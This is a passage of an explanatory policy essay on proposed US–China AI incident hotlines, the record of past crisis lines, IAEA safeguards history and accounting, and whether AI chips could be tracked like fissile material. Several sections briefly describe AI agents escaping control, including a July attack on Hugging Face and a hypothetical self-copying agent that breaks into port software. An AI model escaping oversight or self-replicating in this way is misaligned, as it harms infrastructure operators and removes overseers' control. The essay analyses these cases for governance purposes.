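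On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). He made the proposal, which did not include chip export controls, during talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks were mainly about trade, but China's commerce ministry called the AI part the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

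In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the line as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

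Neither Bessent's reported remarks after the summit nor the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions the incident channel. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met separately in November. The governments had not announced a date for it as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have counted the leaders' meeting as the dialogue.

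The two governments have not said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who will staff the line, or what either side must do after an alert. Nothing published about the AI line includes even a duty to deliver messages promptly, which the 1963 agreement imposed.

### Three designs

Researchers had proposed such lines before the governments agreed on one. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, takes the 1963 hotline and the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents as models. The two countries could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents over the lines they already have. An AI agreement could cover notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, as the 1971 agreement did for missile launches.

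Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, prefer a narrower channel run by technical staff. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the leaders' May 2026 summit in Beijing, limits the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. A model whose performance slowly gets worse would not qualify. In the paper's main example, the US State Department and China's foreign ministry would run the channel. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with frontier developers, and the Cyberspace Administration of China would supply the expertise.

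The same institute has also proposed a standing dialogue. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model it on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces regularly discuss safety at sea. The AI dialogue's members would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, write the procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards.

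| Design | Who would use it | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhl's hotline | Leaders and senior officials | An American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea; a third country's AI amasses money on stock markets and tries to enter critical infrastructure |
| Elmgren and Koh's technical channel | Civilian diplomats and AI specialists | An autonomous system malfunctions; non-state actors steal and spread a model's weights; a compromised AI attacks infrastructure in several countries |
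| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | A coordinating group, with subgroups of technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives | Preparation before destabilising incidents and review after them |

The designs complement one another, since a technical channel would need the definitions that a dialogue is supposed to produce. The September agreement also pairs a dialogue with a channel. But the AI talks began among trade negotiators, and Elmgren and Koh recommend a different forum. They warn that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Such demands would be easier to make where the same officials are already bargaining over tariffs.

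### Whether AI meets the hotline's conditions

In June 1967 President Johnson could tell Moscow what American aircraft were doing because he commanded them, but a president does not have that knowledge of a private company's models. In July 2026 even OpenAI's leaders did not understand what its agents' messages meant, and most American laws and bills that require incident reports give companies three to fifteen days to file them. An American official staffing a line to Beijing therefore could not have sent anything useful during the attack on Hugging Face.

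Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that this could cause confusion, but they argue that a channel takes time to negotiate, so governments should start now and improve reporting in the meantime. This is a good reason to begin, but until reporting improves, governments will be able to share only the incidents they discover themselves or that companies report voluntarily.

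Responsibility is also harder to establish. The Soviet Union could tell an American aircraft from an Israeli one, but almost anyone with enough rented computers can run a model whose weights are public or stolen. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

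Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. Specialists would use it to exchange facts about what is happening, and the governments would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. A warning would then not have to wait for an investigation. But the recipient will want to know above all who is responsible, and may read silence on that point as evasion.

Software may also act faster than the two governments can communicate. In Ruhl's example of a third country's AI, they might have only minutes to act. Elmgren and Koh point out that the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. They propose having technical staff on both ends who follow an agreed procedure and do not need political clearance first.

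That would save hours, which may not be enough. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged an average of roughly eight messages or files a minute. At that rate, they would exchange about 400 in 51 minutes, the time between Kosygin's warning and Johnson's reply in 1967. But the July attack went on for days, so a warning that arrived three hours after it began could still have helped a victim. A line would be poor at stopping an AI incident in its first hour but reasonably useful for limiting one that lasts a week.

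Admitting a fault may also reveal a capability. To warn Beijing that a model had escaped, American officials would have to disclose that an American company had a model that could escape, and perhaps which software flaw it had used. To address this, Elmgren and Koh would make notification voluntary and limit it to technical details that give neither side an advantage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also suggests starting with nonsensitive information, according to EconoTimes, but warns that distrust could hinder even this.

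A voluntary reporting rule is easier to agree on than a mandatory one, but it lets each government keep quiet about its most capable models, whose failures are probably the most dangerous. The main reason for a government to report an incident is to make the other side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. That reason is strong when the other side would notice the incident anyway but weak when it would otherwise stay secret, so the line is likely to carry few reports of near misses.

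The proposers have better evidence that both governments fear the same outcome. Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. For the United States, Elmgren and Koh cite the executive order on frontier models that followed Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. These documented policies show concern about AI accidents in general, but not a willingness to discuss a particular one with a rival.

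At Shenzhen, however, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said after the summit that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Both governments can fear a runaway model and still suspect each other of using AI deliberately. Their interests overlap most when criminals steal a model or a system escapes everyone's control, and least when the system belongs to one of their armed forces. Ruhl's drone in the South China Sea is therefore a harder case than the stolen weights.

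### The record of unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their leaders since 1998, a defence link since 2008 and a cybercrime hotline since 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how the two countries communicated in past crises.

| Year | Event | Attempt at contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
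| 2001 | Collision of a US Navy intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter | The US ambassador called China's foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| 2016 | Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone | Americans radioed the Chinese ship | The crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley used the defence link | Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart |
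| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach their counterparts | They could not get through |
| 2023 | American shooting down of a Chinese balloon | Austin tried the defence link | China refused the call |

Only the 2020 call worked as the Americans had hoped. The true record may be somewhat better, because Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are classified, and successes are easier to keep secret than public refusals. The failures also had different causes. In 2001 the ambassador was already in Beijing, calling a ministry in the same city, so faster equipment would have made no difference.

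Freeman and McFarland offer three explanations. Chinese leaders regard crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for the United States to continue military operations near China that Beijing wants to stop. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would waste that chance. Lower-ranking officials are reluctant to talk to Americans until top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A junior official who spoke too soon could be accused of being under foreign influence.

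The two sides may not agree on what a crisis is. In 2020 China believed an attack might be imminent and welcomed the call. After the balloon incident, its defence ministry replied that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The seatbelt objection is about American ships and aircraft near China, so it applies less to a runaway AI model that threatens Chinese power stations. Chinese officials could still complain that a line excuses American companies for racing ahead. The 2020 case suggests that Beijing would answer if it felt directly threatened. But the need for clearance from the top would apply to AI just as it does to balloons.

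Elmgren and Koh expect the Cyberspace Administration to pass warnings to technical staff without first referring them to political superiors, because it combines expertise with closeness to senior leaders. This is partly an assumption. Freeman and McFarland's account gives reason to doubt that anyone in such an agency would reply unprompted. They favour a remedy they credit to Ruhl, a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the government to anything.

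Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges on the channel when there is no emergency, so that staff know each other and the procedure before they need it. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow and both sides gain from it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise call for regular communication. The hourly tests of the Moscow line and the routine notices between the risk reduction centers offer some support for this approach.

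The Chinese record is less encouraging. China has tended to suspend routine military contacts during a crisis and resume them afterwards, and it cancelled several sets of military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Routine contact does little good if one side suspends it whenever relations are bad. Elmgren and Koh would therefore put the channel in civilian agencies, which they think are less exposed to political shocks, though nobody has tested this for AI.

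Contact has also survived in some cases. Freeman and McFarland describe talks that began under President Eisenhower and continued quietly until 1971, although the two governments did not recognise each other. They also partly credit the success in 2020 to unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned how worried the Chinese were. In both cases the contact was low-profile, so breaking it off would have sent little public signal. An AI channel that two presidents announced at a summit is more tempting to suspend. Routine use by technical staff would probably protect it best if that use attracted little attention.

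### An agent of unknown origin

Suppose copies of an AI agent are running on rented servers in several countries, and nobody knows who started the agent. The copies break into the software that schedules cargo at ports in California and Guangdong, and freight stops moving in both places.

A line is no help for the first few hours, because the port operators think they have an ordinary software fault and neither government has anything to send.

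By evening, American investigators have traced some of the intrusions to servers in China, and Chinese investigators have traced others to servers in the United States. Each government might now suspect an attack, which is when a line is most useful. If Washington sends a list of the affected systems, with times and server addresses, Beijing learns that the Americans are victims too. It can compare the list with its own logs, much as Kosygin could check Johnson's assurances against reports from Soviet ships. The logs are weaker evidence than the ships' reports, because agents can falsify logs and a government could accept some damage at home to disguise an attack.

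The line can also help contain the agent. Each government can order companies on its own territory to shut down the servers on the other's list, which the other could not do itself. Neither can shut down copies in a third country this way, so somebody has to contact that country's government, which is not connected to the line.

American specialists then discover that the agent spreads through an unpatched flaw in the ports' software. Telling Beijing would help protect Guangdong but would also give Chinese hackers a way into American ports that have not yet fixed the flaw. Without an agreed procedure, an official would probably say nothing. In a standing dialogue, the two governments could have agreed beforehand when to share such a flaw and how long to give operators to fix it.

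Two days later, an American company tells the US government that the agent is a copy of one of the company's models. Because the channel is voluntary, Washington does not have to pass this on. Telling China would reveal what the model can do. But if Washington says nothing and Chinese analysts discover where the agent came from, they will have little reason to believe the next American message.

If the evidence instead pointed to a Chinese military unit, the matter would leave the technical channel under Elmgren and Koh's rules. The American president would then have to try the leaders' telephone link, and might get a slow answer, as Clinton did in 1999.

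## The origins of the IAEA and its control of fissile material

IAEA inspectors can check what a government tells them because they measure nuclear material themselves, whereas a US–China line for AI incidents would carry only what each government chose to disclose. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would copy the inspectors' power to check, which the agency took about forty years to acquire in its present form.

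### From international ownership to inspection

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada said they would share basic atomic science only once governments could devise acceptable safeguards, according to Fischer (2007). The following March, a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority published a plan. The group doubted that inspection alone would work, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

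Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. The plan failed, and governments never revived its proposals for international ownership or punishment without a veto.

By the time President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own nuclear bombs despite American secrecy. Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their fissile material to an agency that would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA opened in 1957, mainly to promote nuclear energy. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes a passage of the agency's statute that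 covers only materials, services and equipment that the agency supplied, requested or controlled.

No single disaster led to the creation of the IAEA. Hiroshima had made the danger obvious, but the first attempt to address it failed, and the agency didn't open until eleven years later. The Cuban missile crisis came five years after that. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, credits the crisis with helping to bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty by convincing leaders to do more to prevent nuclear war.

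Inspectors gained their powers in stages. The agency's board approved the first safeguards system on 31 January 1961, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards*.

| Date | Step | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | First safeguards system | Small reactors that an agreement named |
| 1964 | First extension | Large reactors as well |
| 1965–68 | Revised system and its extensions | Also plants that process nuclear material or make fuel |
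| 1970s | Agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All nuclear material in peaceful use in a country |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | More information, and access to more places |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to build them and to accept "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's practical experience grew more slowly than its legal authority. According to an article in the agency's *Bulletin* from around 1980, its inspectors had little experience with plants that extract plutonium from used fuel and none with enrichment plants, the two kinds of plant that matter most for making bombs.

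### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Baker points out that obtaining this material is also the hardest step in building a bomb, while designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple. An inspectorate that controls the material therefore doesn't need to oversee most of physics and engineering.

Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make for different reasons. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and the rest is chemically identical to it. Power stations typically need about 4 per cent uranium-235, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to produce it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

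*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) counted only about 25 civilian plants worldwide that enriched uranium, separated plutonium or made plutonium fuel. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, so inspectors can use instruments to identify them without opening a container.

Centrifuges weaken the chokepoint, however. According to a study by the physicist Marvin Miller that Cochran quotes, a centrifuge plant able to make a bomb's worth of uranium each year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor, not much more than a basketball court. It would also leak very little. Inspectors are good at tracking material they already know about, but they may miss a small secret plant.

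### How much, and how soon

The IAEA measures nuclear material in *significant quantities*. Its safeguards glossary defines one significant quantity as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The agency also estimates how long a prepared country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and has used these estimates to set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

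| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

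The agency can allow itself longer where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared material or activities.

Cochran thinks these figures are too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in an earlier report that a skilled designer needs far less material, and that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. The goals also give inspectors a month, but a country that already has the metal could finish its bomb parts in ten days. Even if inspectors reported it on the first day, diplomats would have little time to respond.

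### A plant that cannot find 20 kilograms

Inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. Any shortage is called "material unaccounted for".

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, which is roughly the scale of the largest commercial plants. According to its records, 200 kg should remain. The staff clean out the equipment and find 180 kg, a shortage of 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities.

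The plant can measure its plutonium only to within about 1 per cent, which for 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Measurement error could easily produce an apparent shortage or surplus of 20 kg.

The agency once used a formula for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives it as

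E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative uncertainty of the measurements and A is the amount of plutonium handled between stocktakings. The figure 3.29 is twice 1.645, and each half does a separate job. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases, they must set the alarm at 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of setting it off, a diversion has to exceed that level by another 132 kg. The total is about 263 kg, enough for some 33 bombs.

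A country that took only 8 kg during the year would have about a 6 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, hardly more than the 5 per cent chance when nothing is missing. Setting the alarm lower would catch more diversions but also produce more false accusations. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off.

More frequent stocktaking makes much smaller losses detectable. The plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and for that amount the same formula gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. (This ignores errors in measuring what is still inside the pipes.) But Kuperman and colleagues note that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the plutonium in the equipment with instruments while the plant is running, which is less exact.

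Large discrepancies have occurred in practice. By 1994, a Japanese fuel plant had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it apparently stuck inside equipment. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, but eventually spent $100 million removing and replacing it, which reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg. At a British plant in 2005, a leak of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for about eight months. Lyman reports that the plant's accountants detected the leak before its safety instruments did. None of this plutonium is known to have gone into a bomb, but these cases suggest that the worked example is realistic.

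The agency reduces its reliance on these sums through *containment and surveillance*, which mostly means seals and cameras. If the seal on a tank of plutonium solution is intact, inspectors have good reason to think nobody has drawn from the tank since their last visit, even if they cannot measure its contents to within 8 kg. Cameras watch the pools that hold used fuel and the route by which it enters the plant. The plant has too many pipes, pumps and valves between the tanks to seal or film, so Kuperman and colleagues consider these methods a useful addition to accounting but no substitute for it.

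Since the mid-1990s, inspectors at enrichment plants have also wiped surfaces to collect stray particles, which can show whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large, secret nuclear weapons programme. Better accounting would have made little difference, because the work took place at sites the accounts did not cover.

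This discovery led the agency to start a reform programme in 1993 and to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol requires a country to give inspectors more information, including about uranium mines, and lets them visit places beyond its declared nuclear plants. Each country must accept it separately. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with full-scope agreements had done so, and the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

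The inspectors did better in North Korea, where their analysis of samples in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused them access to two further sites, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its programme and much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually abandoned them, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

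Inspectors still knew a good deal about the uranium Iran had declared. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, and they had verified all but 8 kg of it, according to the director general's June report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). At 60 per cent, this stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also describes the stock as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

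On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, because it had not cooperated over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but on 20 November Iran cancelled the agreement that set out how inspections would resume. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, which stopped the inspectors' work again.

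In November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not seen any of the sites bombed in 2025, and in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Nobody outside Iran can account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025 (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

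Iran maintains that the attacks and the continuing threats have made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and insist that no technical obstacle to inspections remains. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping others uncertain about its uranium. But its fear of further attacks also has some basis, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is would help anyone who wanted to bomb it.

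Baker judges the overall record favourably and finds no known major failure where full-scope safeguards are combined with the Additional Protocol, whereas the earlier version of the system repeatedly missed secret sites. This is encouraging, but the stronger version has faced few hard tests. A government planning to cheat can decline the protocol, as North Korea did, or stop applying it, as Iran did.

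Nearly all the countries that lacked nuclear weapons in 1968 joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and never built them. Safeguards probably helped by reassuring each country about its neighbours, but they were not the only reason, since many of these countries had a nuclear-armed ally or did not want a bomb.

### Detecting a violation and stopping it

The IAEA cannot punish violators. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Baruch had tried to remove this veto in 1946.

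*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that enforcement depends on the great powers. They both helped and hindered it in Iran, where international sanctions led to the 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal weakened it. The agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons similarly depends on them. It found Syria in violation and suspended some of the country's privileges in 2021, but Russia supported Syria, and stricter measures failed in the Security Council.

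A treaty without inspectors does worse than one with them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it until defectors exposed the work. They conclude that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Their cases support this, but also show that verification can achieve little if a powerful country protects the violator.

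The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the 2025 attacks on Iran. Brundage supports an IAEA for AI, but points out that almost nobody disputed the inspectors' main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Brundage argues that an inspectorate is most useful when countries broadly want the same thing and need assurance that the others are complying, but that it cannot tell them what to do about a country that refuses.

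Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. The American and Israeli governments largely agreed about how much uranium Iran had enriched, but apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Acheson and Lilienthal's group foresaw this difficulty and warned against letting countries run their own enrichment plants. The IAEA still faces it because the treaty allows such plants for peaceful purposes.

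The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that governments would have time to respond if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI might be hours or even seconds for some dangerous changes and months for others, but concedes that nobody knows.

Even so, detection can make enforcement possible. Russia and China took part in the negotiations that produced the 2015 agreement, and they would probably have been harder to persuade if the evidence had come only from American intelligence. The Iranian case has been much less encouraging since then. On 10 June 2026, a year after it had found Iran non-compliant, the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The resolution expressed deep regret over Iran's failure to comply but set no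 date for sending the Security Council the report that the agency's statute requires.

### What the agency depended on

The IAEA needed a material that outsiders can track, and it needed countries to let its inspectors in. In return, countries that gave up nuclear weapons could expect help with reactors, medicine and research. Exporting countries strengthened the bargain in the 1970s by agreeing to sell certain nuclear materials and equipment only under IAEA safeguards. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise share safe uses of the technology, and Belfield would offer access to advanced AI chips.

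A drawback of the bargain was that it spread the technology that inspectors then had to monitor. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, without IAEA safeguards.

Countries also had to believe that inspection would not expose their secrets. In 2004 Brazil, which had given up its pursuit of nuclear weapons, hid much of an enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its designs, according to Kuperman and colleagues. Brazil and the agency reached an agreement later that year. Iran's fears are harder to settle because they concern military attack as well as commercial secrets.

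The agency started small. Baker observes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, and recommends that governments build a limited system for AI that they can expand quickly. This is sensible advice, although it took the discovery in Iraq to close a two-decade-old gap in nuclear verification.

The nuclear system also places the fewest demands on the strongest countries. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, and in these countries the agency inspects only the civilian sites they offer. The superpowers could support strict inspection partly because it applied mainly to other countries. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models, and neither country has ever let the IAEA inspect its nuclear weapons programme.

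## Whether AI chips can serve as the controlled material

The best-known proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It describes an international authority over every project above some level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model. Altman and his colleagues hoped that it could find most of these projects by tracking compute and energy use. It would then monitor chips much as the IAEA monitors plutonium and enriched uranium.

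### What the agency would do

Altman has returned to the idea several times. At a summit in February 2026, he said the world might need something like the IAEA that could respond quickly to new circumstances (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Later that month, AI executives and G7 leaders discussed a forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set global standards for advanced models (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). Altman set out his plan for the forum in July, citing aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Chesterman and Hall replied that a few companies or powerful states should not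 decide AI's future, and called for a global agency (*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, 2026).

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposed that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies to check that both countries kept to agreed limits.

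These proposals would give an agency quite different tasks, and the tasks depend on chips to different degrees.

| Task | Example | What the agency must know about chips |
|---|---|---|
| Set safety standards | Altman's forum | Nothing |
| Inspect the largest data centres | Brundage | Where the large sites are |
| Verify a limit on training | AI Frontiers | How many chips exist, who has them and what they are computing |
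| Share the benefits | Belfield | Who is buying chips, so that it can withhold them from countries that break the rules |

Altman's forum could succeed even if nobody could track chips. Limiting training is the hardest task because one large hidden project could defeat the limit. Sharing benefits requires some control over chip sales. Under Belfield's plan, for example, only countries whose AI regulation met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

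### Why chips look like a chokepoint

The supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) tracks the main AI chips of just five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

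Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks their construction through satellite images and permits, as its *AI data centers* explains. It describes an Amazon site in New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, with a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. By January 2026 the institute had counted AI chips worldwide with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, which together needed about twice as much electricity as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

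Epoch AI produced these figures without the power to inspect sites or demand documents, which comes close to showing that outsiders can count AI chips in bulk. But the figures are based partly on financial reports and analysts' estimates. With a total this large, an inspectorate whose count was wrong by 1 per cent could miss 150,000 chips, enough for about five training runs of the size discussed below.

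An inspectorate with access to the manufacturers' sales records should do better than that. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, whereas operators of plutonium plants have to estimate how much material is stuck in their pipes.

Counting chips, though, is less likely to detect misuse than weighing plutonium. Anyone who wants to make a bomb from a power plant's plutonium has to remove it, and inspectors may then find a shortage in the accounts. But an owner can train a prohibited model without moving any chips, so an inspector who found every chip where the owner had declared it would still not know whether the owner had done so.

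### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the FRONTIER Act. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is about a fifth of the H100's theoretical 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second, because chips in real training runs fall well short of their theoretical speed. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so a developer who wanted to finish in that time would need

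10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

The chips would draw about 45 megawatts at New Carlisle's ratio of power to chips. An inspector would probably notice a project of that size, although the whole New Carlisle site could finish the same run in about four days.

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed for the same result. If that number falls threefold each year, a developer can match the original model two years later with a ninth of the computing, or about 3,200 chips. Threefold has been a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- or fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) inferred one of these, in *The Price of Progress*, from the falling prices of running open models.

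More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only how fast developers can match a capability that already exists.

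| Yearly fall in the compute required | Source of the estimate | Chips needed two years later | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 7,200 | 11 MW |
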